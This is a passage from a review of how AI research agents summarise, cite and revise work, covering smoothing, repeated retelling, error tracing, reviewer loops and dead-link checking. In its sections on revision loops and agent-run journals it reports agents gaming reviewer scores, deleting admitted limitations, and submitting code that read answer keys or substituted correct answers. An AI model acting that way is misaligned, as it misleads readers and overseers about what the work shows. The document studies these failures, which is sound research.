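A report can also overstate what its sources collectively show, which Singha Roy and colleagues call smoothing. They extracted the main conclusions from reports by seven systems. For each conclusion, one agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A model judge then compared the conclusion with all this evidence and scored the smoothing from 1 (none) to 5, with 3 or more counting as materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, 23 to 32 percent of conclusions scored 3 or more for GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, 45 to 60 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 85 to 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research.

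The true rates may be lower. When two annotators scored 73 of the claims, one agreed with only 62 percent of the judge's scores of 3 or more. But the examples are convincing. One report claimed that three techniques, used together, would keep a very large AI model fast. The sources showed that each technique could save computation on its own, but none had tested the combination. A citation check on each technique could find support for all three and still miss that the combination was untested.

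### What repeated summarising does

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news article through chains of 100 retellings by Gemini 3 Flash, asking it each time to share the important parts with the next agent. They tracked 26 details. The name of the city survived every chain, but hedges such as "likely to increase" had a half-life of one retelling. By the end, about a third of the details were left.

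Retelling also toned down exaggerated text. In another test, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with ten versions of a passage on artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 retellings, all ten expressed nearly the same moderate level of confidence. If the same happens to research notes, a reader can't tell from a report's tone whether the original evidence was strong or weak. The tests used one model and short texts. Few research systems have close to 100 handovers, but the hedges disappeared early in the retellings.

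Much of the loss seems to come from summarising earlier summaries. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had agents learn the hidden rules of 56 small text games. Either one agent played a game eight times and remembered everything, or eight agents played it once each, passing on a note of at most 300 characters based on the previous note and their own game. All six models learned less in the chain of eight agents.

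Liu then let each writer see the full record of earlier games while keeping the 300-character limit. In the games with the largest losses, this recovered 70 to 82 percent of what the chain had lost. Telling the writer to record its evidence, or to list what it had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference. Game rules are not scientific findings, but the result suggests that a research agent should go back to the sources when it updates its notes. An agent that has only its old note on Marek's trial can't restore the growing conditions the note left out.

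### Tracing a bad sentence to the agent that caused it

When a report contains an unsupported sentence, the system's developers need to know which agent introduced it. In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues published a method for identifying that agent, which they tested on the open-source systems AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

The method starts from a sentence in the final report whose citations don't support it. A model judge compares the sentence with the text that the orchestrator received, and looks for four kinds of error:

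- The input doesn't fully support the sentence (a hallucination).
- The input supports it, but has no citation for a necessary part.
- The input has a citation, but the sentence has none.
- The sentence has some citations, but not all the ones it needs.

If the judge finds one of these errors, it attributes the error to the orchestrator and stops. Otherwise, it repeats the test on the agent that wrote the supporting input, and keeps working backwards until it finds an error or reaches the original web page.

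To check the judge, graduate students labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two students labelled each sentence independently, and a third settled any disagreement. The judge matched the final label for 76 percent of the sentences, so the results below, which come from 20 research questions, are approximate. The middle column gives the share of each agent's sampled sentences that contained an error, whether or not the sentence influenced the report.

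| System and agent | Sentences with an error | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent chapter writer | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

AI-Q's researcher agents made errors more than twice as often as its orchestrator, yet the test attributed most of the errors in the final report to the orchestrator. This is partly because many of the researchers' faulty sentences never reached the report. The test also checks the orchestrator first and stops at the first error it finds, so it can miss an error made earlier in the process that contributed to the same sentence.

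Agents that summarised one document at a time had much lower error rates than AI-Q, whose search service summarised several pages together. Errors appeared in 0.9 percent of sentences in MS-Agent's page summaries and 14.9 percent in TrajectoryKit's, compared with 62 percent in AI-Q's combined summaries.

The kind of error also differed. In AI-Q, about 31 percent of the final-report errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on the small model gpt-oss-20b, 95 percent were hallucinations, and the orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Hirsch and colleagues think the weaker model is the likely reason, but they did not test this by running the same system with different models.

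In one case, AI-Q's search service summarised articles about a new US Space Force office that would coordinate work near the Moon. It added that the office would put its tracking data into joint databases and share them with civilian users, which none of the articles mentioned. The researcher repeated this in its notes and the orchestrator put it in the report, both times with links to real articles. Both agents had reported their input accurately. In another case, a researcher invented commands for a cloud computing service, and the orchestrator reduced them to a vague sentence that was harder to recognise as false.

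Hirsch and colleagues then tested two fixes on AI-Q, using 50 questions. In one, they replaced the researchers' notes with the original search excerpts, and in the other, they told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each fix raised the share of adequately supported sentences from 64.5 percent to about 70 percent without lowering report quality. The standard errors are about 4 percentage points, so part of the gain could be due to chance.

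### Showing the writer more of each source

In July 2026 Chaganti tested whether a model makes fewer unsupported claims when it is given more of each source. The experiment used the same 63 questions and small model as the search test described earlier. The model wrote each brief from the first 400, 800, 1,200 or 1,500 characters of every source. The cited source supported 45% of the cited claims with 400 characters and 58% with 1,500. Most of the gain came between 400 and 800 characters.

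Chaganti also gave the model the papers it was supposed to cite instead of the ones it had found. With these papers, the supported share rose from 0.37 to 0.58, so with 1,500 characters the model supported its claims equally well from either set. Scores from a second automatic judge also showed that more text helped, but they showed a small difference between the two sets.

The first 400 characters of a paper often end partway through the abstract. Some of the gain may therefore come from reaching the abstract's conclusion, and Chaganti acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of text from that of its position. Even at the best setting, 42 percent of the cited claims had no support. The model has only 4 billion parameters and runs on a laptop, so these rates don't apply to leading research agents.

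Leading agents can still write from very little source text. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19 percent of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. For the rest, Luna relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, near the low end of Chaganti's range.

Singha Roy and colleagues then had both models rewrite their reports under different conditions. Some conditions included the full text of the documents the models had cited, and some included instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The table gives the share of claims with a smoothing score of 3 or more.

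| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Giving the model full documents helped somewhat, but also asking it to include limitations removed more than half of the claims that had been stated without them. A model can only report limitations it has read, and it may still omit them unless asked. The wording of the request probably matters too. When Peters and Chin-Yee told older models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of an overgeneralised summary nearly doubled.

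### When to attach the citations

Most agents cite while they write. Each source has a label, which the model adds to any sentence that uses the source. The model therefore has the source, or at least a note on it, in its context as it writes. But labels get lost when the model merges or rewrites sentences. Hirsch and colleagues found that 48 percent of the errors they traced to AI-Q's orchestrator were sentences with no citation. An instruction to avoid uncited information cut that share to 13 percent. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited the code of an internal note, which is meaningless to readers.

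An agent can also write first and look for sources afterwards, as the AI Scientist does when it searches Semantic Scholar for papers to cite. This can fill gaps, but a search for a paper that supports a finished sentence tends to find one, even if most of the literature contradicts it. The citation also wrongly implies that the sentence came from that paper.

Repairing citations after writing can leave a report citing fewer of the relevant papers. In short briefs written by a model, Chaganti tried deleting unsupported claims, rewriting them, and attaching different sources to them. All three methods raised the share of supported claims from 0.44 to between 0.66 and 0.69, but lowered the share of relevant papers cited from 0.39 to between 0.27 and 0.30. The model had written the briefs from small amounts of each source, so the results don't show how well repair would work on a better draft.

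The remaining option is to select quotations first and write from them, as WebGPT did. Replacing AI-Q's notes with search excerpts, a step in this direction, raised the share of citations that supported their sentences from 87.6 to 94.1 percent. Software can guarantee that quotations match the source word for word, as it did in GopherCite. Spitale and Germani point out that a citation to a forty-page report is a link "in name only", whereas a quotation gives the reader a specific passage to check.

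A quotation can still mislead if it leaves out its context. Hirsch and colleagues found this problem in 3.8 percent of AI-Q's excerpts and 6.4 percent of MS-Agent's. Quotations are also less useful for a conclusion that rests on many papers, because no single passage supports it. For such a conclusion, the agent should select passages for and against it, and consult both while it writes.

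## Revising the work on a reviewer's feedback

An agent can answer a reviewer's comment with new evidence or just with more cautious wording, as the tomato example showed. Whether a revision loop makes a report more reliable depends on what the reviewer can check and what the agent does with the comments.

### How the loop works

A review loop usually runs like this:

1. The agent writes a draft.
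2. The reviewer reads it and returns comments, a score or both.
3. The agent revises. Depending on its tools, it may only edit the text, or it may also search again and run new experiments.
4. The reviewer reads the new version, and the cycle repeats.
5. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, when the score passes a threshold, or when the reviewer has no serious objections left.

The reviewer can be the same model as the writer or a different one. The same model can review the draft in the conversation that produced it or in a fresh session. In the original conversation, the model still has its earlier reasoning in its context and may repeat that reasoning instead of questioning it.

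A reviewer that remembers earlier rounds can check whether the agent addressed its comments, but its first opinion may influence its later ones. A reviewer without memory judges each version afresh, but it can't tell whether the agent fixed an earlier problem or deleted the passage that contained it.

A reviewer's comment, such as "the 30 percent figure lacks its conditions", gives the agent a specific problem to fix. A score doesn't, but software can use it to choose between versions and to decide when to stop revising.

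How much a review helps with verification depends mostly on whether the reviewer can open the sources, code and logs or reads only the text. Most of the systems below read only the text, which takes much less work.

### Early work on self-correction

Researchers first studied a simpler loop, in which a model answers a question, criticises its own answer and tries again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models could not improve their reasoning this way without outside feedback. It also noted that self-correction uses extra model calls, so a fair test compares it with other methods that use the same amount of computing. *CRITIC* (2023) found that self-correction without outside feedback brought small gains or made answers worse, and recommended feedback from external tools.

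Finding the error seems to be the difficult part. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites Kamoi and colleagues (2024), who traced the failures to error detection. This makes sense, because a model that got a fact wrong when it wrote a sentence will probably get it wrong again when it checks the sentence.

Later work has been somewhat more positive. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models can recover from errors planted in their reasoning. Much of the other work has sought better feedback. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, identifies three sources of outside feedback: trained critic models, external knowledge, and tools that can run and check the output. A reviewer agent can use all three, but if it only reads the draft, its feedback depends entirely on the model's own judgement.

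### Using a second model

A different model might catch errors missed by the model that wrote the work. Song tested this on 30 pieces of work (code modules, software tutorials and presentation scripts) that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, each with five planted errors. The reviewers were Opus 4.6, both in the original conversation and in a fresh session, and three models from other developers.

Reviewing in a fresh session made little difference. Song scored reviews by F1, which combines precision and recall. The same model scored 28.6 percent in a fresh session and 27.1 percent in the original conversation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier report by Song had found a significant advantage for fresh sessions, but that test used only the first of three runs. Song also discarded one of the self-review runs. In that run, 92 percent of the findings appeared word for word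 in the script that had written the data files, so Song couldn't confirm that they were the model's unedited output.

GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside reviewers, did not score significantly better than the writer's own model in a fresh session. But the two found partly different errors. Both found 41 percent of the errors that either found, compared with 52 percent for two fresh sessions of the writer's model. Together, one review from each model caught 56.7 percent of the planted errors, while two reviews by the writer's model caught 42.7 percent.

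The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from the variety, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, came from a different developer than the writer's model but did no better.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) found a larger benefit from combining reviewers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. However, Litvak did not measure false positives, so a reviewer that objected to every sentence would score very well on this test. Combining reviewers also increases the number of mistaken objections.

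Mistaken objections matter in a loop because the agent acts on them. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) counted how often a review led to a fix and how often it broke code that had worked:

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 | +21 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | +15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
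| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | −10 |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the stronger writer on these tasks, and its work was significantly worse after a review by GPT-5.5 than with no review. A stronger writer leaves the reviewer fewer failing drafts to fix and more working drafts to break, so the reviewer has to be more accurate to improve the results. The final pass rates of the two mixed pairings did not differ significantly, so the table doesn't show that either pairing produces better code overall.

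*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested a wider range of models by having ten models each review 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong and half correct. Each wrong piece was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. Seven reviewers, including all four Claude models, were lenient and accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct code. The reviewers told the wrong code from the correct code in only 4 to 19 percent of the pairs.

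One way to separate a reviewer's skill from its strictness is to subtract the share of correct code it rejects from the share of wrong code it rejects. A reviewer that guesses scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. None of the ten reviewers scored above 0.15, so replacing a lenient reviewer with a strict one would have changed the kind of mistakes without much reducing their number. The reviewers had limited information about each change and might have done better with more.

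### AppliedScientist: revising rejected papers

In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested a full revision loop on 30 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. ICLR had rejected 25 and narrowly accepted 5. All 30 had public code that could run on a single graphics processor.

The system has two agents, a "scientist" and a "reviewer". The scientist edits the code, runs experiments and rewrites the paper, and it keeps every earlier draft, review and result. It has to leave the paper's central contribution alone, so it records a comment as unresolved if resolving it would mean replacing that contribution. The reviewer sees only the current manuscript and has no memory of earlier rounds. It searches an index of about a million papers for related work, excluding any too recent for the original writers to have known about. It then sends the scientist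 a list of strengths, numbered weaknesses, suggestions and a score.

In one example, the reviewer read a paper on attacks that plant hidden triggers in image models. It pointed out that the perfect trigger detection the paper reported came from only 15 test queries. The reviewer also found that the paper had tested its main claim on specially constructed tasks, and suggested repeating the test on the standard datasets, an experiment the scientist can run in response.

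Vats and colleagues compared three sources of guidance, with five rounds of revision for each:

| Condition | Guidance for the first revision | Guidance for the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Human-initialised | The conference's written reviews | A new AI review of the latest version |
| AI-initialised | An AI review of the original paper | A new AI review of the latest version |
| Self-revision | A fixed prompt to find and fix the main weaknesses | The same fixed prompt |

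The reviewer's scores rose much more in the two conditions with reviews than under self-revision. Whether revision started from human or AI reviews made almost no difference by the fifth round. When it started from human reviews, the average score rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best revision of each.

The same AI reviewer had both guided the revisions and scored them, so Vats and colleagues also had the papers scored by an outside one, Stanford Reviewer. *Tech Overview*, by Jiang and Ng, describes it as a free online tool that reads a paper's PDF and compares it with related work. The scientist never received Stanford Reviewer's reviews. The average score from this tool also rose, from 5.50 to 6.15 for the best revisions, and Vats and colleagues conclude that the gains are real.

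Stanford Reviewer scored only the human-initialised papers, not the AI-initialised or self-revised ones, so there is no outside evidence that guidance from a reviewer works better than self-revision. In the comparison between guided and self-revising agents, only the guided agents had received comments and scores from the reviewer that then judged their work. Some of the difference could come from learning what that reviewer scores highly.

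The best-revision figures also make the improvement look larger than it was. Vats and colleagues list every score for ten randomly chosen papers, and these scores vary a lot. One paper started at 7 and then received 5, 5, 7, 4 and 7. The averages for the ten papers are:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.3 |
| Revision 1 | 5.0 |
| Revision 2 | 5.1 |
| Revision 3 | 5.8 |
| Revision 4 | 5.7 |
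| Revision 5 | 5.8 |
| Best revision of each paper | 6.6 |

By the last round, the papers had gained 0.5 points, compared with 1.3 for the best revisions. Choosing the highest of several scores raises the average even when nothing has improved. If repeated scores for an unchanged paper had a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest of five would be about 1.2 points above the paper's true average. These ten papers still improved somewhat, but the improvement took three rounds to appear.

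The loop was much better at fixing weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons or weak evidence, than weaknesses in the idea, such as a lack of novelty. Vats and colleagues sorted the reviewer's criticisms into these two groups and found that the scientist resolved 128 of 150 execution weaknesses (85 percent) but only 2 of 18 idea weaknesses (11 percent).

The second figure partly reflects the rules, since the scientist was not allowed to replace the central idea. The objections mostly seem fair. Of the 17 remaining objections to the idea in the final reviews, 14 cited specific earlier work. Vats and colleagues checked the 23 cited papers and found that all of them existed and supported the objections. In a separate sample of 500 rejected ICLR papers, a model attributed 48 percent of rejections to execution, 35 percent to the idea and 17 percent to both. If that is right, about half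 of rejected papers have a problem with the idea, which more revision can't be expected to solve.

AI judgements about ideas in general call for some caution. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate machine-generated research ideas based on the scientists' own papers. Automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did better, by up to 27 percent.

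The execution figure has a different weakness because neither reviewer could check whether the new experiments ran as the papers describe. The AI reviewer was told not to audit the code because other reviewers would do that, but the loop had no other reviewers. Stanford Reviewer doesn't look at code either. The 128 resolved weaknesses therefore show only that the revised papers answered the comments.

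Each paper took about nine hours and cost about $65. A scientist with a rejected paper and working code might well find that worthwhile, as long as someone checks the new results.

### APRES: improving only the presentation

A revision loop can also raise scores without adding evidence. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that rewrites papers to make them clearer, with instructions not to change the experimental results.

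APRES first develops a rubric for scoring papers. One agent proposes a rubric, a second scores thousands of papers against it, and a statistical model uses those scores to predict how many citations each paper received in its first year. The system changes the rubric and repeats the process, keeping the versions that give the best predictions. The average prediction error with the final rubric was 19.6 percent lower than with the next best method.

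A reviewer agent then scores a paper against the rubric and writes comments, a rewriter edits the text, and the reviewer scores it again. The system continues from the best-scoring version. Human experts preferred the revised papers to the originals 79 percent of the time.

That is a good result for an editing tool, since a clearer paper is easier to read and check. But if the original analysis contained a mistake, the revised paper repeats it more clearly, and a higher predicted citation count doesn't make the finding more likely to be true. When a reviewer comments that the evidence is weak, AppliedScientist can run another experiment, whereas APRES can only change how the paper describes the evidence it already has.

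Agents that are free to run new experiments may still edit the text instead. 凤凰网's *智能的边界* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and about $3,000 of model use to write research papers. When the agents received negative feedback, they usually added patches and notes to their existing conclusions rather than redesigning the experiments. They spent less than half the money.

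### How often an AI reviewer is wrong

Lu and colleagues built an Automated Reviewer to score the AI Scientist's papers, and tested it on human-written papers first. The reviewer uses the model o4-mini, which writes five separate reviews of a paper following the guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. The model then acts as the area chair, who makes the decision at a real conference, and combines the reviews into a meta-review with a final verdict.

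Lu and colleagues compared the reviewer's verdicts with ICLR's decisions. They separated papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, from older ones. In the table below, the false positive rate is the share of papers rejected by ICLR that the reviewer accepted, and the false negative rate is the share of papers accepted by ICLR that the reviewer rejected. Balanced accuracy is the average of the reviewer's accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected papers.

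| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 66% | 52% | 17% |
| Human reviewers | 66% | 17% | 52% |

The human figures come from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees independently reviewed the same papers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the figures being compared come from different sets of papers.

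The claim that the Automated Reviewer performs comparably with humans holds for its balanced accuracy, but not for the kinds of errors it makes. Human reviewers reject about half of the good papers and accept few bad ones, while the Automated Reviewer accepts most of the good papers and about half of the bad ones. On the 2025 papers, its false positive rate was no better than that of random decisions.

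The difference matters because most submissions are not good enough. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 papers deserve acceptance. With the 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer accepts 83 percent of the good papers and 52 percent of the others:

- Good papers accepted: 0.83 × 300 = 249
- Other papers accepted: 0.52 × 700 = 364
- Share of accepted papers that are good: 249 / (249 + 364) ≈ 41 percent

With the human error rates, reviewers accept 144 good papers and 119 others, so about 55 percent of the accepted papers are good. A paper picked at random would have a 30 percent chance of being good, so acceptance adds fairly little evidence of a paper's quality.

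A rejection from the Automated Reviewer is more informative than an approval. It rejects 51 good papers and 336 others, so about 87 percent of its rejections are correct. A developer could reasonably use it to discard weak papers, but its approval does not mean that a paper is finished.

A loop that runs until the reviewer accepts makes the problem worse, because a bad paper gets several chances. Imagine an agent that makes no real improvements but submits the paper up to five times. If the reviewer's errors were independent from one round to the next, the chance of at least one acceptance would be

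1 − 0.48⁵ ≈ 97 percent

The errors won't be fully independent, because the same model is reading nearly the same paper each round, so the true figure should be between 52 and 97 percent. An eventual acceptance is weaker evidence of a paper's quality when the system allows more rounds.

Stanford Reviewer has a similar tendency. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it on 100 accepted ICLR papers and 100 rejected ones. Stanford Reviewer doesn't give a verdict, so they judged whether each review amounted to an acceptance. By that measure, it accepted 76 percent of the accepted papers and 52 percent of the rejected ones. Its average scores for the two groups differed by 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 points for the human reviewers.

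Jiang and Ng report a more favourable result. In their test, the correlation between the tool's score and one human reviewer's score was 0.42, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers. Both results can be true because human reviewers often disagree with each other, and the conference removes some of this noise by averaging several opinions. The human scores also helped to determine the conference's decisions, which gives them an advantage when scores are compared with those decisions.

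### Why a score that guides revision stops being independent

A reviewer's score depends partly on the quality of the work and partly on other things, such as confident wording. The score is still some evidence of quality for papers that nobody has revised to suit that reviewer. But an agent that revises repeatedly on the reviewer's feedback keeps whatever changes raise the score. If a confident paragraph raises it as much as a week of experiments, the agent can get the same reward for much less work. After several rounds, the score may have risen a lot while the quality has barely changed.

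Teachers have the same problem with practice exams. A student who has practised on one exam for weeks will do well on it, but the score no longer shows how well they know the subject.

AI reviewers respond to things other than quality. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites experiments in which rhetorical changes altered AI review scores without changing the papers' content. It also cites BadScientist, a project in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82 percent of fabricated papers, depending on the set-up.

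To catch changes that raise only one reviewer's score, developers usually keep a second reviewer out of the revision loop and use it only for the final assessment, as AppliedScientist did with Stanford Reviewer. This works less well when the two reviewers have the same preferences. Stanford Reviewer's scoring formula comes from ICLR reviews, and AppliedScientist chose its own reviewer partly for agreement with ICLR decisions. Both reviewers read only the manuscript, so a convincing description of an experiment that went wrong could raise both scores.

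Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. Song cites Kim and colleagues' analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, and larger, more accurate models made more similar errors.

### Reviewers that run the code

The evidence so far suggests that feedback from a reviewer who sees only the paper's text improves the writing and sometimes prompts useful new experiments, but does little to verify the results. A reviewer who also has access to the code and data can verify more.

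*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which auditors looked for hidden methodological failures in papers by AI systems. The set of cases was balanced, so guessing would be right about half the time. The auditors were right 53.7 percent of the time when they had only the manuscript, and 81.5 percent when they also had the files from the work.

Zhang and colleagues found that AI-written papers scored lower when reviewers could read the code and logs as well as the text. They had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers. Stanford Reviewer gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45, between the averages for human papers that ICLR had rejected and accepted. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with read-only access to the code and logs. The average score dropped by 0.85 points for Claude Code's papers, 0.86 for Kimi Code's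 and 0.42 for Codex's. The second set of reviews also used different models and instructions, so access to the files may not explain the whole drop. Zhang and colleagues also inspected the papers themselves and judged that none met the standard of a top conference.

Scientists have noticed the same advantage in reviews of human research. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One wrote that the human reviewers were very good and that the AI reviewers were better only at checking the code. Another said an AI reviewer had found a computational bias in the code that nobody could have found by reading the manuscript.

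*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the largest test of agents reviewing one another, which Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the company alphaXiv led in 2026. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies and shared them on a preprint server. Most of the studies concerned small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code. People set the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers.

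In the last week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal. Its referees, which read only the text, wrote 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about 4 cents each. The study tested them on 16 drafts with a known flaw and a corrected version of each. The referees identified the flaw in 11 of the 16 flawed drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because these openly described the limitation. The agent that edited the journal said text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

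This could give agents in a loop an incentive to hide limitations. An agent that admits one may receive the same objection in every round, and the easiest way to stop the objection is to delete the admission. Litvak's results suggest that reviewers might not notice the deletion, since the seven planted errors that no reviewer caught were all cases where Litvak had removed information from a paper.

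The agents did much better when they looked at the code. At one point the journal's referees stopped working because the credit for running them had run out, and the editor read the code of three waiting submissions itself. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious problem in each:

- One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- One prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
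- One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from the reported 91.7 percent to 64.6 percent, which was no longer statistically significant. Agents can evidently find their own mistakes when they look for them in the files, although they were lenient when checking their own work in the *Into the Unknown* benchmark.

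Running code also showed which criticisms mattered. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' comments into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. Major criticisms overturned a paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones did so in 24 of 120. The text-only referees were therefore useful for raising possible problems, but nobody could tell which of their major criticisms were right until the scripts had run. An agent that revised its paper in response to all the major criticisms would have weakened many sound conclusions.

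Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer new concepts. According to Maier, two Gemini models compared the rigour of 202 of the agents' papers with that of human preprints by reading the text, and the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

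Rerunning code can't settle every question about a result. In the study, 68 percent of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect treated this as proof that no effect existed. This is a mistake of interpretation, since a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Rerunning the code wouldn't expose the mistake, because it would reproduce the same correct number. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. One plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

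Thorough review also takes time. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), a team of agents produced notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science within weeks. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that reviewing everything would take them months. Reviewer agents can shorten that work if they run the code and report what they checked, but a person still has to decide whether the results support the paper's claims.

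## Checking that citations exist and support the claims

A literature report may have a hundred or more citations, and somebody has to find out which of them hold up. People and software check them in much the same order:

1. Split the report into claims.
2. Pair each claim with its citation.
3. Test whether the cited paper or page exists.
4. Fetch its text.
5. Find the passage that bears on the claim.
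6. Judge whether the passage supports the claim.
7. Look for contrary evidence elsewhere.

Errors can get through at every step, and most automatic checkers stop at the sixth.

### Splitting the report and pairing claims with citations

Suppose the tomato report cites Marek for the sentence "The bacterium raises dry weight in salty soil and speeds up germination", but Marek measured only dry weight. A checker that judges whole sentences will mark this one unsupported and score it 0 percent. A checker that splits it into two claims will mark the dry weight claim supported and the germination claim unsupported, for a score of 50 percent.

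Splitting sentences into smaller claims makes errors easier to locate, but a model has to do the splitting, and a fragment such as "it speeds up germination" loses its context. Hirsch and colleagues check whole sentences because research agents usually attach citations to sentences. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) also checks whole sentences, gives the checker the full report as context, and counts a sentence as unsupported if any part of it is unsupported.

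Some sentences, such as those that announce the next topic, need no citation. Hirsch and colleagues have a model decide which sentences need a citation and discard the others. If the model wrongly discards a factual sentence, nobody checks it.

Pairing claims with citations is hard because writers often put one citation at the end of several sentences. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) applies such a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. If the agent meant it only for the last sentence, the earlier ones will probably fail the check. A checker that pairs the citation with only the last sentence would treat the others as uncited, so a measure that covers only cited claims would ignore them.

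### Testing whether the source exists

The quickest way to check a cited link is to open it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) collected more than 200,000 links from the output of commercial models. When a link didn't open, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed and had since gone offline. If there was no copy, they classed the link as hallucinated, meaning the model had probably made it up.

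They tested ten models on 100 research questions. Depending on the model, 5 to 18 percent of the links didn't open, and 3 to 13 percent had apparently never existed. The results for individual models cover about 23,000 links, and five of the ten are shown here:

| Model | Links | Did not open | Apparently never existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
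| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Most of the other links came from a second test, in which three models answered questions from 32 academic and professional fields. About 8 percent of those links didn't open. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 4.0 percent in mathematics and 17.4 percent in healthcare and medicine.

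The two kinds of dead link need different fixes. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research led to pages that had once existed, so the agent had probably found them in an out-of-date search index. A fresher index would help with these. None of GPT-4o's dead links had an archived copy, which suggests that the model wrote those addresses without retrieving anything. For links like these, the developer could restrict the model to citing pages it has opened.

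The archive is incomplete, so some links classed as hallucinated may be real pages that it never visited. Rao and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds, but this error makes them too high.

To correct dead links, Rao and colleagues wrote urlhealth, a small program that the model can call while it writes. The program requests the page and reports whether the link is live, dead but archived, probably hallucinated, or of unknown status. The model can then replace a bad link and check again. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another breakdown in the same paper lists 1.8 percent of GPT-5.1's final links as hallucinated, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the improvement is large.

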